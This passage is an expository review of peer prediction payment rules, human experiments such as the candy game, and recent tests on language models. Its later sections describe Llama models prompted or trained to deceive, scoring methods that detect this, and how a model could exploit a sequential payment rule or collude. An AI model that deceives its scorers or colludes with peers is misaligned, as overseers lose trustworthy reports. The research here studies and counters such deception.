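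Knowing which house is the bonus house also helps a child whose peer is honest. She can report truthfully at the bonus house, where she matches her peer with probability 0.63, and say MM at the penalty house whatever she holds. Because MM is the rarer candy, her second report matches with probability only 0.45. She earns 0.63 − 0.45 = 0.18 on average, instead of the 0.125 she would earn by reporting truthfully at both houses, and half of her reports no longer depend on what she saw. So if an experimenter explains the rule with an example such as "the first house is the bonus house", and the example is true, the experimenter is describing a different game.

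### When players share a cue

Keeping the bonus task secret does not help if players can coordinate on something other than their signals. Suppose the houses are numbered and two children both say MM at odd numbers and GB at even numbers. They always match on the bonus task. The penalty tasks are two different houses, which are both odd or both even about half the time. Each child therefore earns about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without looking at any candy, which is four times the reward for honesty.

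House numbers work well because both children see the same number and the numbers split the tasks evenly. If the numbers were a signal, the matrix entries would be plus and minus 0.25, the largest possible with two answers. The entries for the candies are only 0.0625 in size because two children at the same house often receive different ones. The rule rewards any reports that match more often on the same task than on different tasks, and the centre cannot tell from the payments alone what made them match.

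The tipping points return. A truthful player earns nothing from a peer who follows the house number, since the number is unrelated to the candy. If a share *z* of peers follow the numbers and the rest are truthful, telling the truth earns (1 − *z*) × 0.125 and following the numbers earns *z* × 0.5, so the two are equal when *z* is 0.2. A player could also use both the candy and the number, but this barely changes the result. When the two suggest different answers, a child with GB earns more by following the number once more than about 18 per cent of her peers do. For a child with MM, the threshold is about 22 per cent.

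The centre can remove this cue by numbering the houses in an independent random order for each child. Neither child can then use her own odd houses to predict the other's, so the strategy earns zero. But shuffling does not hide a cue that belongs to the task, such as the length of an essay or the colour of a picture's top-left pixel. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that correlated agreement resists it if the positive entries of the matrix for the intended signal add up to more than those for any other cue the players might use. The candies fail this test because their positive entries add up to 0.125, while those for the odd and even house numbers add up to 0.5.

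Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that no payment formula can solve the problem in general. In their model, players can observe two signals about an object. The high-quality signal is what the centre wants to know, but it can take effort to obtain. The low-quality signal, such as the number of spelling mistakes in an essay, takes no effort and may be irrelevant. They prove that for every rule that pays only on the basis of reports and doesn't require knowing the probabilities, there are situations in which truthfully reporting the high-quality signal is not the best equilibrium for every player. When that signal takes effort to obtain, there are situations in which every player prefers an equilibrium based on the low-quality one.

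The proof starts with two signals, each of which players could report honestly in equilibrium, where the first pays at least as much as the second. If the first is the worthless cue and the second is the information the centre wants, the reports have the same statistical pattern as before. The payments are therefore the same, and players earn at least as much by reporting the cue. If the cue also takes less effort, they are strictly better off reporting it.

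This shows only that such situations exist, and other tasks may not contain a cue as good as house numbers. Players also have to settle on the same cue and how to turn it into answers, which strangers may find difficult. The theorem does not cover a centre that knows the probabilities, but that knowledge helps only if the centre uses it. In the candy game, the centre could notice that the children agree every time, although honest reports from the same house should agree only 63 per cent of the time. Correlated agreement with the correct matrix does not check this and still pays them 0.5.

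Gao and colleagues propose checking some reports against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant who marks a few essays. Their simplest scheme pays players for agreeing with the trusted report when there is one and pays a flat sum otherwise. It never compares players with each other, so if checks are frequent enough, honest reporting is a player's best strategy whatever the others do.

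Gao and colleagues prove that if truth is to be the best equilibrium for everyone, paying for unchecked reports by peer prediction takes at least as many checks as the simple scheme, which pays a flat amount for them. The proof covers all the peer prediction rules they know of, including the multi-task ones, and its assumptions include a low-effort signal spread evenly over the possible answers. When a player's peers all report such a signal, the player loses money by reporting something else, so the checks have to make up for this loss as well as for the effort of looking. With a flat payment, they only have to cover the effort.

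### Do learners end up truthful?

In their population simulations, Shnayder and colleagues tested the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule as well as output agreement. They measured each equilibrium's *basin of attraction*, the set of starting populations that eventually reach it. The truthful equilibrium's basin was small under output agreement, but under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule it covered the whole strategy space for any binary game with correlated signals.

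The payoffs of the candy game explain this result. If a share *t* of the population is truthful and the rest always give one of the two answers, truthful players earn 0.125 × *t* and the others earn zero. The truthful share therefore always grows, though very slowly at first if few players are truthful. The simulations left out inversion, which Shnayder and colleagues consider unnatural and which earns no more than truthfulness. With inversion included, a population that started with more inverters than truthful players would end up inverting.

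They also simulated the grading questions from the online courses, starting each from 100 random mixtures of strategies. Correlated agreement was among the rules that most reliably led to truthful reporting, while results for the direct extension of the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule varied widely from question to question. They estimated the signals from grades that students had submitted, so the results depend on those grades being roughly honest.

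Feng and colleagues study two learners, Alice and Bob, instead of a population. In each round, both see a signal for the same new task and choose one of the four pure strategies. A player earns 1 if her current report matches her peer's current report and loses 1 if it matches her peer's *previous* report. The previous round replaces a randomly drawn penalty task.

A common assumption is that learners have *no regret*, meaning that, averaged over a long run, they do no worse than if they had used the best single strategy throughout. Feng and colleagues prove that no payment rule that looks back a fixed number of rounds can guarantee truthful reporting from this assumption alone. In the candy game, for example, if Bob always says GB, all four of Alice's strategies earn her nothing, so she has no regret if she always says GB too. The same is true of Bob, so the two can continue like this forever.

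Their positive result concerns learners who keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned and choose based on these totals. A learner must be at least as likely to choose a strategy as any other with a lower total, and must almost always choose a strategy that is far enough ahead. Several standard learning algorithms work this way when their settings are held fixed, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of a strategy each time it would have paid.

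The proof uses two properties of the payments. First, a constant answer cannot build up a lead. A player who always says MM gains 1 when her peer switches to MM and loses it when the peer switches back, so her total stays between −1 and 1. Second, truth and inversion always earn opposite amounts. If Alice leans towards truth and Bob towards inversion, both tend to lose until one of them changes. Once both lean the same way, each tends to gain, which makes them lean further. They end up both truthful or both inverting. Feng and colleagues count either outcome as success, since a centre that does not know the prior cannot tell the two apart.

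The theorem published at NeurIPS in 2022 was too strong. Sergey Alexeev found a problem with its convergence claim, and a revised version of the paper adds a condition. The probability of choosing anything other than the leading strategy must shrink to zero quickly enough as the lead grows, where before it only had to shrink to zero. Suppose a learner tries another strategy with probability one over the size of the lead. The lead grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so her probability of choosing the leading strategy approaches one, but she never stops experimenting and her choices never settle completely. Multiplicative weights meets the new condition because its probability of experimenting falls exponentially.

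In the revision, Feng and colleagues also present the simulations only as illustrations, not as evidence. The signal probabilities listed in the original added up to 1.2, and the ones used in the code did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The measure of convergence also counted runs in which both players settled on an uninformative strategy.

Even the corrected theorem applies to fewer games than the equilibrium result, because it requires the condition that makes truthful reporting a strict equilibrium under output agreement. It covers the candy game but not the disappointed-rater example.

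The theorem also restricts how players can use what they remember. In the sequential version, a player who sees her peer's last report knows which answer will be penalized. If the peer last said GB, saying GB now pays her −1 or 0, while saying MM pays 0 or 1. So in any single round, she never does worse by saying the opposite of her peer's last report, whatever she holds. Against a truthful peer in the candy game, this earns 0.495 per round, compared with 0.125 for honesty. If both players start doing this after a round in which they agreed, they switch answers together every round and each earns 1 each time.

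The learners in the theorem cannot discover this because they compare only the running totals of four fixed strategies. A language model with the earlier rounds in its prompt would have all the information needed to discover it. A centre can prevent it by collecting all the reports before drawing the bonus and penalty tasks at random, as in the original rule.

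## What did human players do?

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play the candy game. They compared four peer prediction rules with a flat payment. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games. Two thirds of the players who received the flat payment were truthful throughout. Most players under the peer prediction rules were not, and very few groups ended with everyone telling the truth.

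### How the game worked

Players learned the story of the houses and the clown from an 11-page tutorial, mostly in pictures. They could play only if they then scored at least 80 per cent on a quiz within three attempts, and 79 per cent of them did. In the peer prediction games, they played in groups of three or four that stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds, which typically took about five minutes. In each round, a player saw her own candy and chose what to tell the clown. She could also see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds, but players could not message each other.

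The game used the same probabilities as the candy example, with MM slightly rarer than the other candy. Each player received $1.00 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to her average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. Nobody could take part twice. The order of the payment table's rows and columns and the order of the answer buttons varied randomly between players, so a preference for one answer cannot come from its position on the screen.

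Gao and colleagues worded the game to make lying seem acceptable, because Mechanical Turk workers often expect misbehaviour to lead to rejection or punishment. They wrote about "making a claim", told players they could claim either candy, and stressed that the clown had no way to check. This wording helps isolate the effect of the payments, but it also removes a reason for honesty present in most surveys, where the person asking normally wants the truth and says so.

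### The five treatments

In treatments 1 and 2, three players formed a group, and each player's payment depended on the report of one of the other two, chosen at random.

| Own report | Peer's report | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | MM | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| GB | GB | $1.20 | $1.50 |
| MM | GB | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| GB | MM | $0.30 | $0.10 |

Treatment 2 pays a player $0.10 whatever happens and another $1.40 for a match, so it is output agreement on a different scale and has the same equilibria. Truthful players would average $0.98 per round, and players who all gave the same constant answer would get $1.50. Treatment 1 pays more for agreeing on MM than for agreeing on GB. Truthful players would average $0.91 per round, while players would get $1.50 if they all always answered MM and $1.20 if they all always answered GB.

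Truthful reporting is fragile in such small groups. The tipping points are 19 and 21 per cent in treatment 1, and in treatment 2 they are the 15 and 25 per cent already calculated for output agreement. In a group of three, a single constant reporter makes up half of each other player's potential peers. That is above all four tipping points, so the other two have a reason to make the same constant report.

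Treatments 3 and 4 used groups of four and paid each player according to the reports of all three others. The payments followed versions of the several-peer rules that Jurca and Faltings designed to make constant answers unattractive.

| Others who report MM | Treatment 3, own report MM | Treatment 3, own report GB | Treatment 4, own report MM | Treatment 4, own report GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.10 | $0.15 |
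| 1 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
| 3 | $0.80 | $0.90 | $0.15 | $0.10 |

In treatment 3, four players who all give the same answer get $0.80 each, and any of them could get $0.90 by switching, so it is not an equilibrium for everyone to always give the same answer. It is still an equilibrium for three players to always give one answer and the fourth to always give the other. The three then earn $1.50 each and the fourth earns $0.90, about what she would average if everyone were truthful ($0.91).

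In treatment 4, it is again an equilibrium for all players to always give the same answer, but this pays only $0.15, compared with an average of $0.50 when everyone is truthful. The incentive to be truthful is much stronger for a player holding MM than for one holding GB. If the other three players are truthful, a player holding MM expects $0.62 from telling the truth and $0.31 from lying, while a player holding GB expects $0.39 and $0.37. If just one of the others always says MM, a player holding GB expects more from saying MM ($0.59) than from saying GB ($0.51).

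In the last treatment, each player received a flat $0.90 per round, about what a truthful player could expect to earn in treatments 1 and 3. These 411 people each played alone for 20 rounds and saw nobody else's reports.

### Inferring strategies from reports

The experimenters knew every candy and every claim, but they could rarely identify a player's strategy from a single claim. Gao and colleagues therefore fitted a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model in which something unobserved, here the player's strategy, changes from one step to the next and affects what the observer sees.

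In the model, the population uses a small number of strategies, each again written as the chances of reporting MM after MM and after GB. Each player starts with one strategy and, after every round, either keeps it or switches to another, with fixed probabilities. Gao and colleagues searched for the strategies and switching probabilities that made the observed reports most likely, repeating the search from 100,000 random starting points. Four strategies scored best in each treatment on a standard criterion that penalises extra complexity. They then worked out each player's most likely sequence of strategies and counted a game as reaching an equilibrium when all its players' strategies fitted that equilibrium.

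Most of the fitted strategies resembled the ones in the theory, although the method did not require them to. In treatment 1, for example, they were (1.00, 0.99), almost exactly constant MM; (0.99, 0.04), nearly truthful; (0.13, 0.09), close to constant GB; and (0.82, 0.45), a mixture. Players rarely switched strategies, keeping each one for about ten rounds on average.

None of the fitted strategies in the peer prediction treatments resembled inversion, although inversion is an equilibrium in at least the first three. A strategy resembling inversion did appear under the flat payment, at (0.16, 0.96). Some people apparently told the clown the opposite of what they had received when their report didn't affect their pay.

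A weakness of the method is that the switching probabilities do not depend on what a player's peers have just done, even though players could see this and probably reacted to it. The model can therefore be used to describe how strategies spread through the population, but not to explain why a particular player changed hers. As a simpler check, Gao and colleagues also looked for games in which every report from some round to the end fitted the same equilibrium, and found almost identical results.

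### What the players did

| Treatment | Truthful players | Games at a shared constant answer by the end | Games at the truthful equilibrium by the end | Average payment (if all truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 15% throughout | About 46% at MM | 5% or less | $1.13 ($0.91) |
| 2 | 32% at the start | 36% at GB | Less than 4% | $1.05 ($0.98) |
| 3 | 20% throughout | Not an equilibrium | None | $0.87 ($0.91) |
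| 4 | 16% throughout | Less than 2% at MM, none at GB | None | $0.57 ($0.50) |
| Flat payment | About 67% throughout | Played alone | Played alone | $0.90 |

In treatment 1, the share of games at the MM equilibrium rose from 8 per cent to about 46 per cent. A third of the players used the constant MM strategy throughout, and another third switched to it during the game, even though GB is the more common candy. The two tipping points are almost equal in this treatment, so players probably chose MM because agreeing on it pays $0.30 more than agreeing on GB.

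Treatment 2 removed that difference in payment. Gao and colleagues thought this might make it harder for players to settle on a constant answer, and at first more players were truthful (32 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in treatment 1). But 36 per cent of the games ended at GB. Nearly all the players who started out truthful and then switched strategy went to GB, and some said in the exit survey that they chose it after noticing that others were more likely to receive that candy. The prior was enough for these players to choose between the two answers when the payments favoured neither.

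The average payment in treatment 2 corresponds to matching a peer about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for honest players. Coordination brought only a modest gain over the whole game because many groups took several rounds to coordinate and others never did.

The rules in treatments 3 and 4 deterred constant answers. Fewer than 5 per cent of the games in treatment 3 reached the arrangement in which one player always contradicts the other three. But no game in either treatment became truthful. Kong and colleagues suggest that people may fail to tell the truth in such experiments partly because there are several equilibria. If so, this can only be part of the reason, since players did not return to truthful answers even when the constant equilibria were removed or offered little reward.

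More than half of the players in treatment 3 used a strategy close to tossing a coin, (0.54, 0.42). Gao and colleagues suggest that these players may have been exploring because they could not decide what to do under such a complex rule. Everyone tossing a coin is also an equilibrium in this treatment, and 11 per cent of the games appeared to reach it. If all three of a player's peers use the (0.54, 0.42) strategy, she earns more by reporting GB whichever candy she holds, though when she holds MM the gain over reporting truthfully is only about 2 cents.

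In treatment 4, 26 per cent of the players were using constant MM by the end, while none of the fitted strategies was close to constant GB. Gao and colleagues point to the higher payments for reporting MM as an explanation. The players earned more on average than a truthful group would have.

### Do people often settle on the same answer?

In treatment 1, roughly half of the groups had agreed on a constant answer by the end, and in treatment 2 more than a third had. Almost none did when the rule made a shared answer unprofitable. Dishonesty was common under all four rules, but agreeing on a constant answer was common only when it paid well and the payment table was simple enough to make this obvious.

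The number of truthful games understates how honest individual players were, because a game counts as truthful only if everyone in it is truthful at the same time. If 20 per cent of players are truthful and fall into groups of four at random, all four will be truthful in fewer than 1 game in 600. Even if about 67 per cent are truthful, as under the flat payment, only about 30 per cent of random groups of three will be entirely truthful. Comparing individual players is fairer, and the difference is still very large. In the three peer prediction treatments with a reported figure, 15 to 20 per cent of players were truthful throughout, against about 67 per cent under the flat payment.

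It is less clear what people would do in a single round. At the start of treatment 1, 8 per cent of games were at the MM equilibrium, which could happen without coordination if about 43 per cent of players each chose MM independently. The large increase came later, when players could see what others had reported. The estimates for the first round also depend on later rounds. The fitted strategies rarely change, so a player who reports MM in every later round probably counts as a constant reporter in round 1 too, even if she was telling the truth then.

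### Why were people on the flat payment more honest?

Gao and colleagues conjecture that telling the truth was the easiest choice for players whose pay did not depend on their reports, while a payment table prompts players to look for something better. They conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth takes about as much effort as behaving strategically.

The comparison does not isolate the payment rule, because the flat-payment players were also alone and had no peers to imitate. A treatment in which three flat-payment players could see each other's claims would have separated the two influences, but Gao and colleagues did not run one. People in different treatments also took part at different times, because the researchers used the results of earlier treatments to design later ones. The players' quiz results did show a similar understanding of the task across treatments.

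The candy game also favours a flat payment because players get the signal without effort. A worker who has to read an essay before grading it may not read it if her pay is the same either way, and peer prediction is partly meant to prevent this. Lehmann makes this objection and adds that the game was very easy to manipulate and gave players many rounds to learn how. Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, object that repeated play of this kind is far from normal online work. Gao and colleagues proposed testing games in which honesty takes more effort, and matching players with new partners in every round. With fixed partners, a player may accept a lower payment now to influence what the others do later, so the one-round equilibria do not cover everything that rational players might do.

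The players saw what each combination of reports would pay, but the experimenters did not explain the purpose of peer prediction or tell them that honesty was an equilibrium. The result therefore applies to people who have a payment table and permission to lie. It does not show how people would respond to a request for the truth or a credible explanation of why honesty pays.

### Experiments with real tasks

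Almost all the evidence that people stop reporting truthfully and settle on the same fixed answer comes from this experiment, which used one set of probabilities and one pool of American online workers. Other researchers have compared people's reports with those of their peers in more realistic tasks and found little sign of this behavior, but they could not observe the participants' private signals.

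Faltings and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct number was 34. The researchers told some workers that the images contained 60 devices on average, which gave them an obvious number to agree on without counting. One payment scheme, close to output agreement, paid $0.01, plus $0.04 if a worker's count was within one of another worker's. Under this scheme, the average answer of the workers who had read the false hint was off by 3.3, compared with 26 if they had all said 60.

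This rules out most workers having written 60, but not a minority having done so. If 13 per cent of the workers had written 60 and the others had been right on average, the error would have been about the same. The scheme also did not clearly improve on a flat payment. The error after the false hint was 5.6 when workers received a flat $0.05 but 2.8 when they received a flat $0.01, so the agreement bonus may not have caused the lower error among workers who were offered it.

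Faltings and colleagues got better results with the *peer truth serum*, which pays less for agreeing on an answer that people expected beforehand. A match near the supposed average earned $0.01, and any other match earned $0.06. The error fell to 0.8, significantly less than with the flat $0.05, but the difference from the simple agreement bonus narrowly missed statistical significance.

Shnayder and colleagues contrast this experiment with the candy game and note that researchers disagree about whether uninformative equilibria are a problem in practice. They find the evidence from the candy game compelling and point out that coordinating is harder when there are many possible answers. The counting task also required effort, and workers answered only once, without first watching what others did. Any of these differences could explain why no uninformative equilibrium was apparent.

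Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, tested three ways of rewarding students for grading each other's quizzes in a university course on artificial intelligence. One group received a fixed number of bonus points, one received points for agreeing with another grader, and one received points from a version of the peer truth serum that uses the students' reports to estimate how common each grade is. The groups switched schemes between quizzes, and the study used the teaching assistants' grades as the correct answers.

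The first two quizzes showed no significant differences. For the third, the researchers increased the number of partial solutions each student graded from 4 to 10. The students then made errors in 12.0 per cent of their grades with fixed points, 10.5 per cent with points for agreement and 6.9 per cent with the peer truth serum. Only the advantage of the peer truth serum was statistically significant, and each group had just 14 to 16 students. Unlike in the candy game, rewarding agreement did not make the grading noticeably worse than a fixed reward did. But these students had the correct solutions in front of them, and they had first answered a practice question about the reward for a correct grade when the other graders were also correct. Both would have made honest grading an obvious way to coordinate.

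An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann reviews, is closer to the candy game, but participants had to work for information. They were asked which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one. Before answering, they could draw marbles from the true box, but each draw required an extra unpaid task. Some received a flat payment, some bet on the correct answer, and some bet on what the other participants would say. Those who bet on each other did more of the extra tasks than those on the flat payment, but fewer than those who bet on the truth. People who put in more effort predicted more accurately. The payment rule differs from the three considered here, but the result supports the view that a flat payment did so well in the candy game partly because looking at the candy required no extra work.

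### Dasgupta–Ghosh and correlated-agreement payments

In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020), 891 Mechanical Turk workers spent a week forecasting the answers to 18 questions about sport, politics and economics, and entertainment, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would rise above $6,500 on a certain day. One group received daily payments based on correlated agreement. A second was paid for accuracy once the outcomes were known. Two more groups were also paid for accuracy, but one received daily correlated-agreement payments as well, and workers in the other were told each day how their correlated-agreement score ranked.

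Workers who received daily payments based on their peers' forecasts updated their own forecasts more often. But workers paid for accuracy, with or without the daily ranking, were generally the most accurate.

Lehmann sharply criticizes this study, pointing out that the average forecast in every group was worse than a random guess. He also says that the workers' reports were compared with averages from an earlier forecasting tournament instead of with each other's. Mandal and colleagues instead say that they scored each forecast against those of 100 other users and used the tournament data to construct the scoring matrix and set the payment sizes. Either way, nobody knows what each worker privately believed, so the study cannot show who was honest. Forecasts also fell into ten bands instead of two. Workers never saw the payment formula, but they could try out different forecasts to see how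 their payment would change.

The classroom experiment is indirectly connected to the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment. Radanovic and colleagues prove that one form of their rule gives the same incentives as the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment when it uses only two tasks to estimate how common each answer is. In the classroom, however, they used all the relevant grades for this estimate, and the students had more than two grades to choose from.

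None of these experiments used a Dasgupta–Ghosh or correlated-agreement payment with signals assigned by the experimenter, so only theory and simulations support the prediction that people would be more truthful in the candy game under these rules than under output agreement. Treatment 3 is a reason for caution, because its rule also removed the shared constant equilibria and players reported almost at random. A rule with bonus and penalty tasks is at least as hard to explain as Treatment 3's rule, and its average reward for honesty in the candy game is small.

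## Have language models been tested in these games?

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have given language models private binary signals and told them that output agreement, the Dasgupta–Ghosh payment or correlated agreement would determine their earnings. Such an experiment would be easy to score, because the experimenter could compare each report with the signal behind it. In the closest studies, researchers either compute peer prediction payments without telling the models about them or tell the models the payment rule for a different game. These studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about the candy game.

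### Peer elicitation games

The peer elicitation games of Chen and colleagues most resemble the binary game. A generator model answers a multiple-choice question, and three discriminator models each judge whether the answer is correct. The discriminators are Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek LLM 7B Chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The generator is also Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so one discriminator judges answers written by a copy of itself.

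The payment rule needs several tasks, and the experiments use batches of eight. The centre splits each batch into two groups. For every pair of discriminators, it counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs in each group. Suppose that in a group of four tasks both models say "correct" twice and "incorrect" once, and on the remaining task the first says "correct" and the second "incorrect". The centre multiplies the two agreement counts and subtracts the product of the two disagreement counts:

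2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2.

This number is the *determinant* of the table of counts. The centre multiplies the determinants of the two groups, and a model's payment is the sum of these products over its peers. If a model always reports "correct", the "incorrect" row of its table contains only zeros, so the determinant is zero and the model earns nothing.

The same calculation can be done with the candy game's probabilities in place of counts. It gives 0.265 × 0.365 − 0.185 × 0.185 = 0.0625, which is also the size of the entries in the correlated-agreement matrix. The two numbers are always equal when there are two signals. The absolute value of the determinant is called *determinant mutual information*, and it measures how strongly two players' reports are related. If players do not simply tell the truth, the determinant becomes 0.0625 × *d* × *d*′, where *d* and *d*′ again measure how closely each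 player's reports follow her signals. With two groups of four tasks, the expected payment from one peer is

(12 × 0.0625 × *d* × *d*′)² = 0.5625 × *d*² × *d*′².

The 12 is the number of ordered pairs of different tasks in a group of four. Because of the square, a child who inverts her reports while her peer is truthful earns as much as she would by telling the truth. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, she would lose 0.125. Chen and colleagues prove that truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other strategy earns more, whatever the peers do. In the candy game, however, inversion always earns the same as truth-telling, and every strategy earns zero against a peer who always gives the same report.

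### How the payment reaches the models

The discriminators' prompt describes them as expert evaluators, shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks for "A" if the answer is correct or "B" if it is not. It does not mention payment or other models.

The researchers first record the probability that each model gives to each verdict. The algorithm *online mirror descent* then multiplies each probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to add up to 1. The factor is larger the more the payment would rise if that verdict became more likely. Suppose a model gives "correct" a probability of 0.6, and the payment favours "correct" over "incorrect" by one unit. With the learning rate of 0.1 used in the experiments, one update raises the probability to 0.62, and ten raise it to 0.80.

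Recording the initial probabilities took about 10 minutes per 1,000 questions. The updates took less than 20 seconds per dataset, on a much less powerful graphics card, because they change the recorded probabilities, not the models. The experiment therefore does not show what a model would report if it read the payment rule.

### What improved

Chen and colleagues compared the method with four other methods on school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), a broad test of academic knowledge (MMLU) and difficult graduate-level science questions (GPQA). One of the other methods builds on the consensus game of Jacob and colleagues (2023), which rewards a generator and a discriminator for agreeing with each other. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote.

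| Questions | Consensus-game method | Best of the four other methods | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.5% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 59.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 16.5% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gains over the best alternative range from about 3 to 11 percentage points. On GPQA, even the improved score is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The consensus-game method shows no sign of collapsing into uninformative answers, since its accuracy is close to that of picking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. But a majority vote's accuracy does not show which strategy each model follows.

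The gains in accuracy do not establish that the payment made the models more truthful. In the theory, a truthful player reports the signal she already has, which here is the model's own judgement, and reporting a fixed judgement honestly can't make it more accurate. On ARC-Challenge, the distilled DeepSeek model went from 57 to 86 per cent, DeepSeek LLM from 60 to 86 per cent, and Qwen from 83 to 85 per cent. The two weaker models must have changed a large share of their verdicts. Either their first verdicts misrepresented what they could tell about the answers, or the algorithm moved the models towards their peers' verdicts.

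The payment formula suggests that models moving towards their peers' verdicts plays a large part. Suppose a peer says "correct" on three of the four tasks in a group. Saying "correct" on one of those three tasks adds 1 to a model's determinant for the group, and saying it on the fourth subtracts 3. As long as the determinant for the other group is positive, the model gains by copying its peer on every task. In the original theory, a player cannot do this because she reports before she knows her peer's report. In this experiment, the algorithm goes over the same questions for ten rounds, each time adjusting a model's verdicts using payments that depend on its peers' verdicts on those questions. Chen and colleagues describe the result as "cross-agent learning", in which the models align with confident and truthful peers.

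Copying does not explain all of the results. In one sample question, the generator gave a correct answer that only one discriminator accepted. After the updates, all three discriminators had reversed their verdicts, including the one that had been right. This made the majority vote correct, but it is hard to describe it as three models reporting judgments they had held all along.

This is a problem only if someone treats the accuracy gains as evidence about truthful equilibria. The method is still useful for getting better answers, because it pools the judgements of several weak models without using any correct answers.

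### What the convergence theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove that the algorithm's probabilities converge to "the unique Nash equilibrium", in which every discriminator is truthful. The learning rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/*t*^*p* after *t* rounds, with *p* between one half and 1. A separate theorem shows that each model's average regret approaches zero, because its total regret grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds.

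The truthful equilibrium cannot be the only one in the whole game, because any combination of uninformative strategies is also an equilibrium, as Feng and colleagues found for the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. The theorem assumes that the models start close to truthful reporting and that the updates keep them there, which excludes these other equilibria. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model fine-tuned to be truthful. The theorem therefore does not show that models would reach truthful reporting from an arbitrary start.

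Even near truthful reporting, the candy game violates one of the proof's assumptions. The proof requires the payment to be concave, which means that each further step away from truthful reporting must reduce the payment by at least as much as the last. But the payment is proportional to *d*². Lowering *d* from 1 to 0.9 reduces the payment by 19 per cent of its value at *d* = 1, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces it by only another 17 per cent of that value. The proof therefore doesn't apply as written, although this doesn't make truthful reporting unstable. A player whose reports are even slightly more truthful than inverted still earns more by becoming more truthful, provided that her peer's reports carry some information. The experiments also differ from the theorem by using a fixed learning rate and only ten rounds by default.

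Chen and colleagues also assume that the discriminators' judgements are independent conditional on the correct answer, because the models run separately. But separate models can still make the same mistakes, and are likely to if they learned from similar text. In one of the sample questions, all three discriminators initially accepted the claim that a mouse running from a coyote is an example of learned behaviour. The payment rewards agreement on such errors just as it rewards agreement based on any other shared cue.

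### Scoring free-text answers

Qiu and colleagues also keep the payment outside the prompt, but their models write whole answers. An answer's score is the increase in the log probability that the expert model assigns to another participant's answer after reading the answer being scored.

In the candy game, a truthful report of MM raises the probability that a truthful peer reports MM from 0.45 to 0.589. The report therefore scores 0.27 if the peer reports MM and −0.29 if she reports GB. Averaged over all signals, truthful children score about 0.03 each. If every child always reports GB and the expert knows it, each child scores zero, because no report changes the prediction.

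For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and 37,079 questions from 85 domains. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters. Training on the expert's scores repaired more of the damage from earlier deceptive training than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's ratings did. The scores also helped detect deception without any training. A judge that rated answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

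These models deceived because they had been prompted or already trained to, not in response to expected rewards. Most participants in the training experiment were honest, so it did not test whether a group would settle on a shared uninformative answer. The theorems cover only a single participant who deceives while the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an open problem, although they report some initial results on it.

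A shared constant answer might be a bigger problem here than the candy calculation suggests. If every participant wrote the same unusual sentence, an expert with no information about the arrangement would probably assign that sentence a low probability at first and a much higher one after seeing a copy. The score could then reward a sentence unrelated to the question.

### Experiments that state a rule

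*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) is closer to the candy game in that the experimenters assign each model a private value and can compare it directly with the model's bid. Bidders in this auction do best by bidding their true value. In 30 runs with Llama 4 Scout, the winning bid was the true value of 90 every time. In 30 runs with Llama 3.1 8B, this happened once, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

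Both models faced the same auction, so a result for one model may be weak evidence about another, even one from the same developer. The first run of the experiment understated Scout's honesty because the model numbered the steps of its reasoning and the software took the first number in each response as the bid. A similar error could make a truthful player in the candy game look like a liar if, for instance, a program took the first candy she mentioned as her answer.

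In the auction, unlike in peer prediction, bidding truthfully is the best strategy no matter what the other bidders do. A model that bids truthfully might still misreport in the candy game under output agreement if it expected its peers to report GB.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes scoring conditions to models. In one experiment, a model sees its proposed answer, the evidence and its initial confidence, then states a final confidence under one of three conditions. These are a neutral condition, a "Selection-only" condition and one that uses the Brier score, a proper scoring rule based on the squared error of a stated probability. The models in the paper's other experiments include Qwen3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The experiment differs from a binary peer prediction game because the model reports a degree of confidence, and the Brier score compares that report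 with the outcome instead of with a peer's report.

Like output agreement, the game in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) rewards models for giving the same answer as another player, but the models try to find a common answer rather than report a private observation.

### From a signal to a report

To play the candy game strategically, a model has to update the probabilities of the two houses after seeing its candy, use them to predict its peer's report, and choose the report that pays more. A truthful model can skip these steps and report the candy it saw. Truthful reports therefore wouldn't show that a model can reason about the game, and false reports might come from a mistake in one of the steps.

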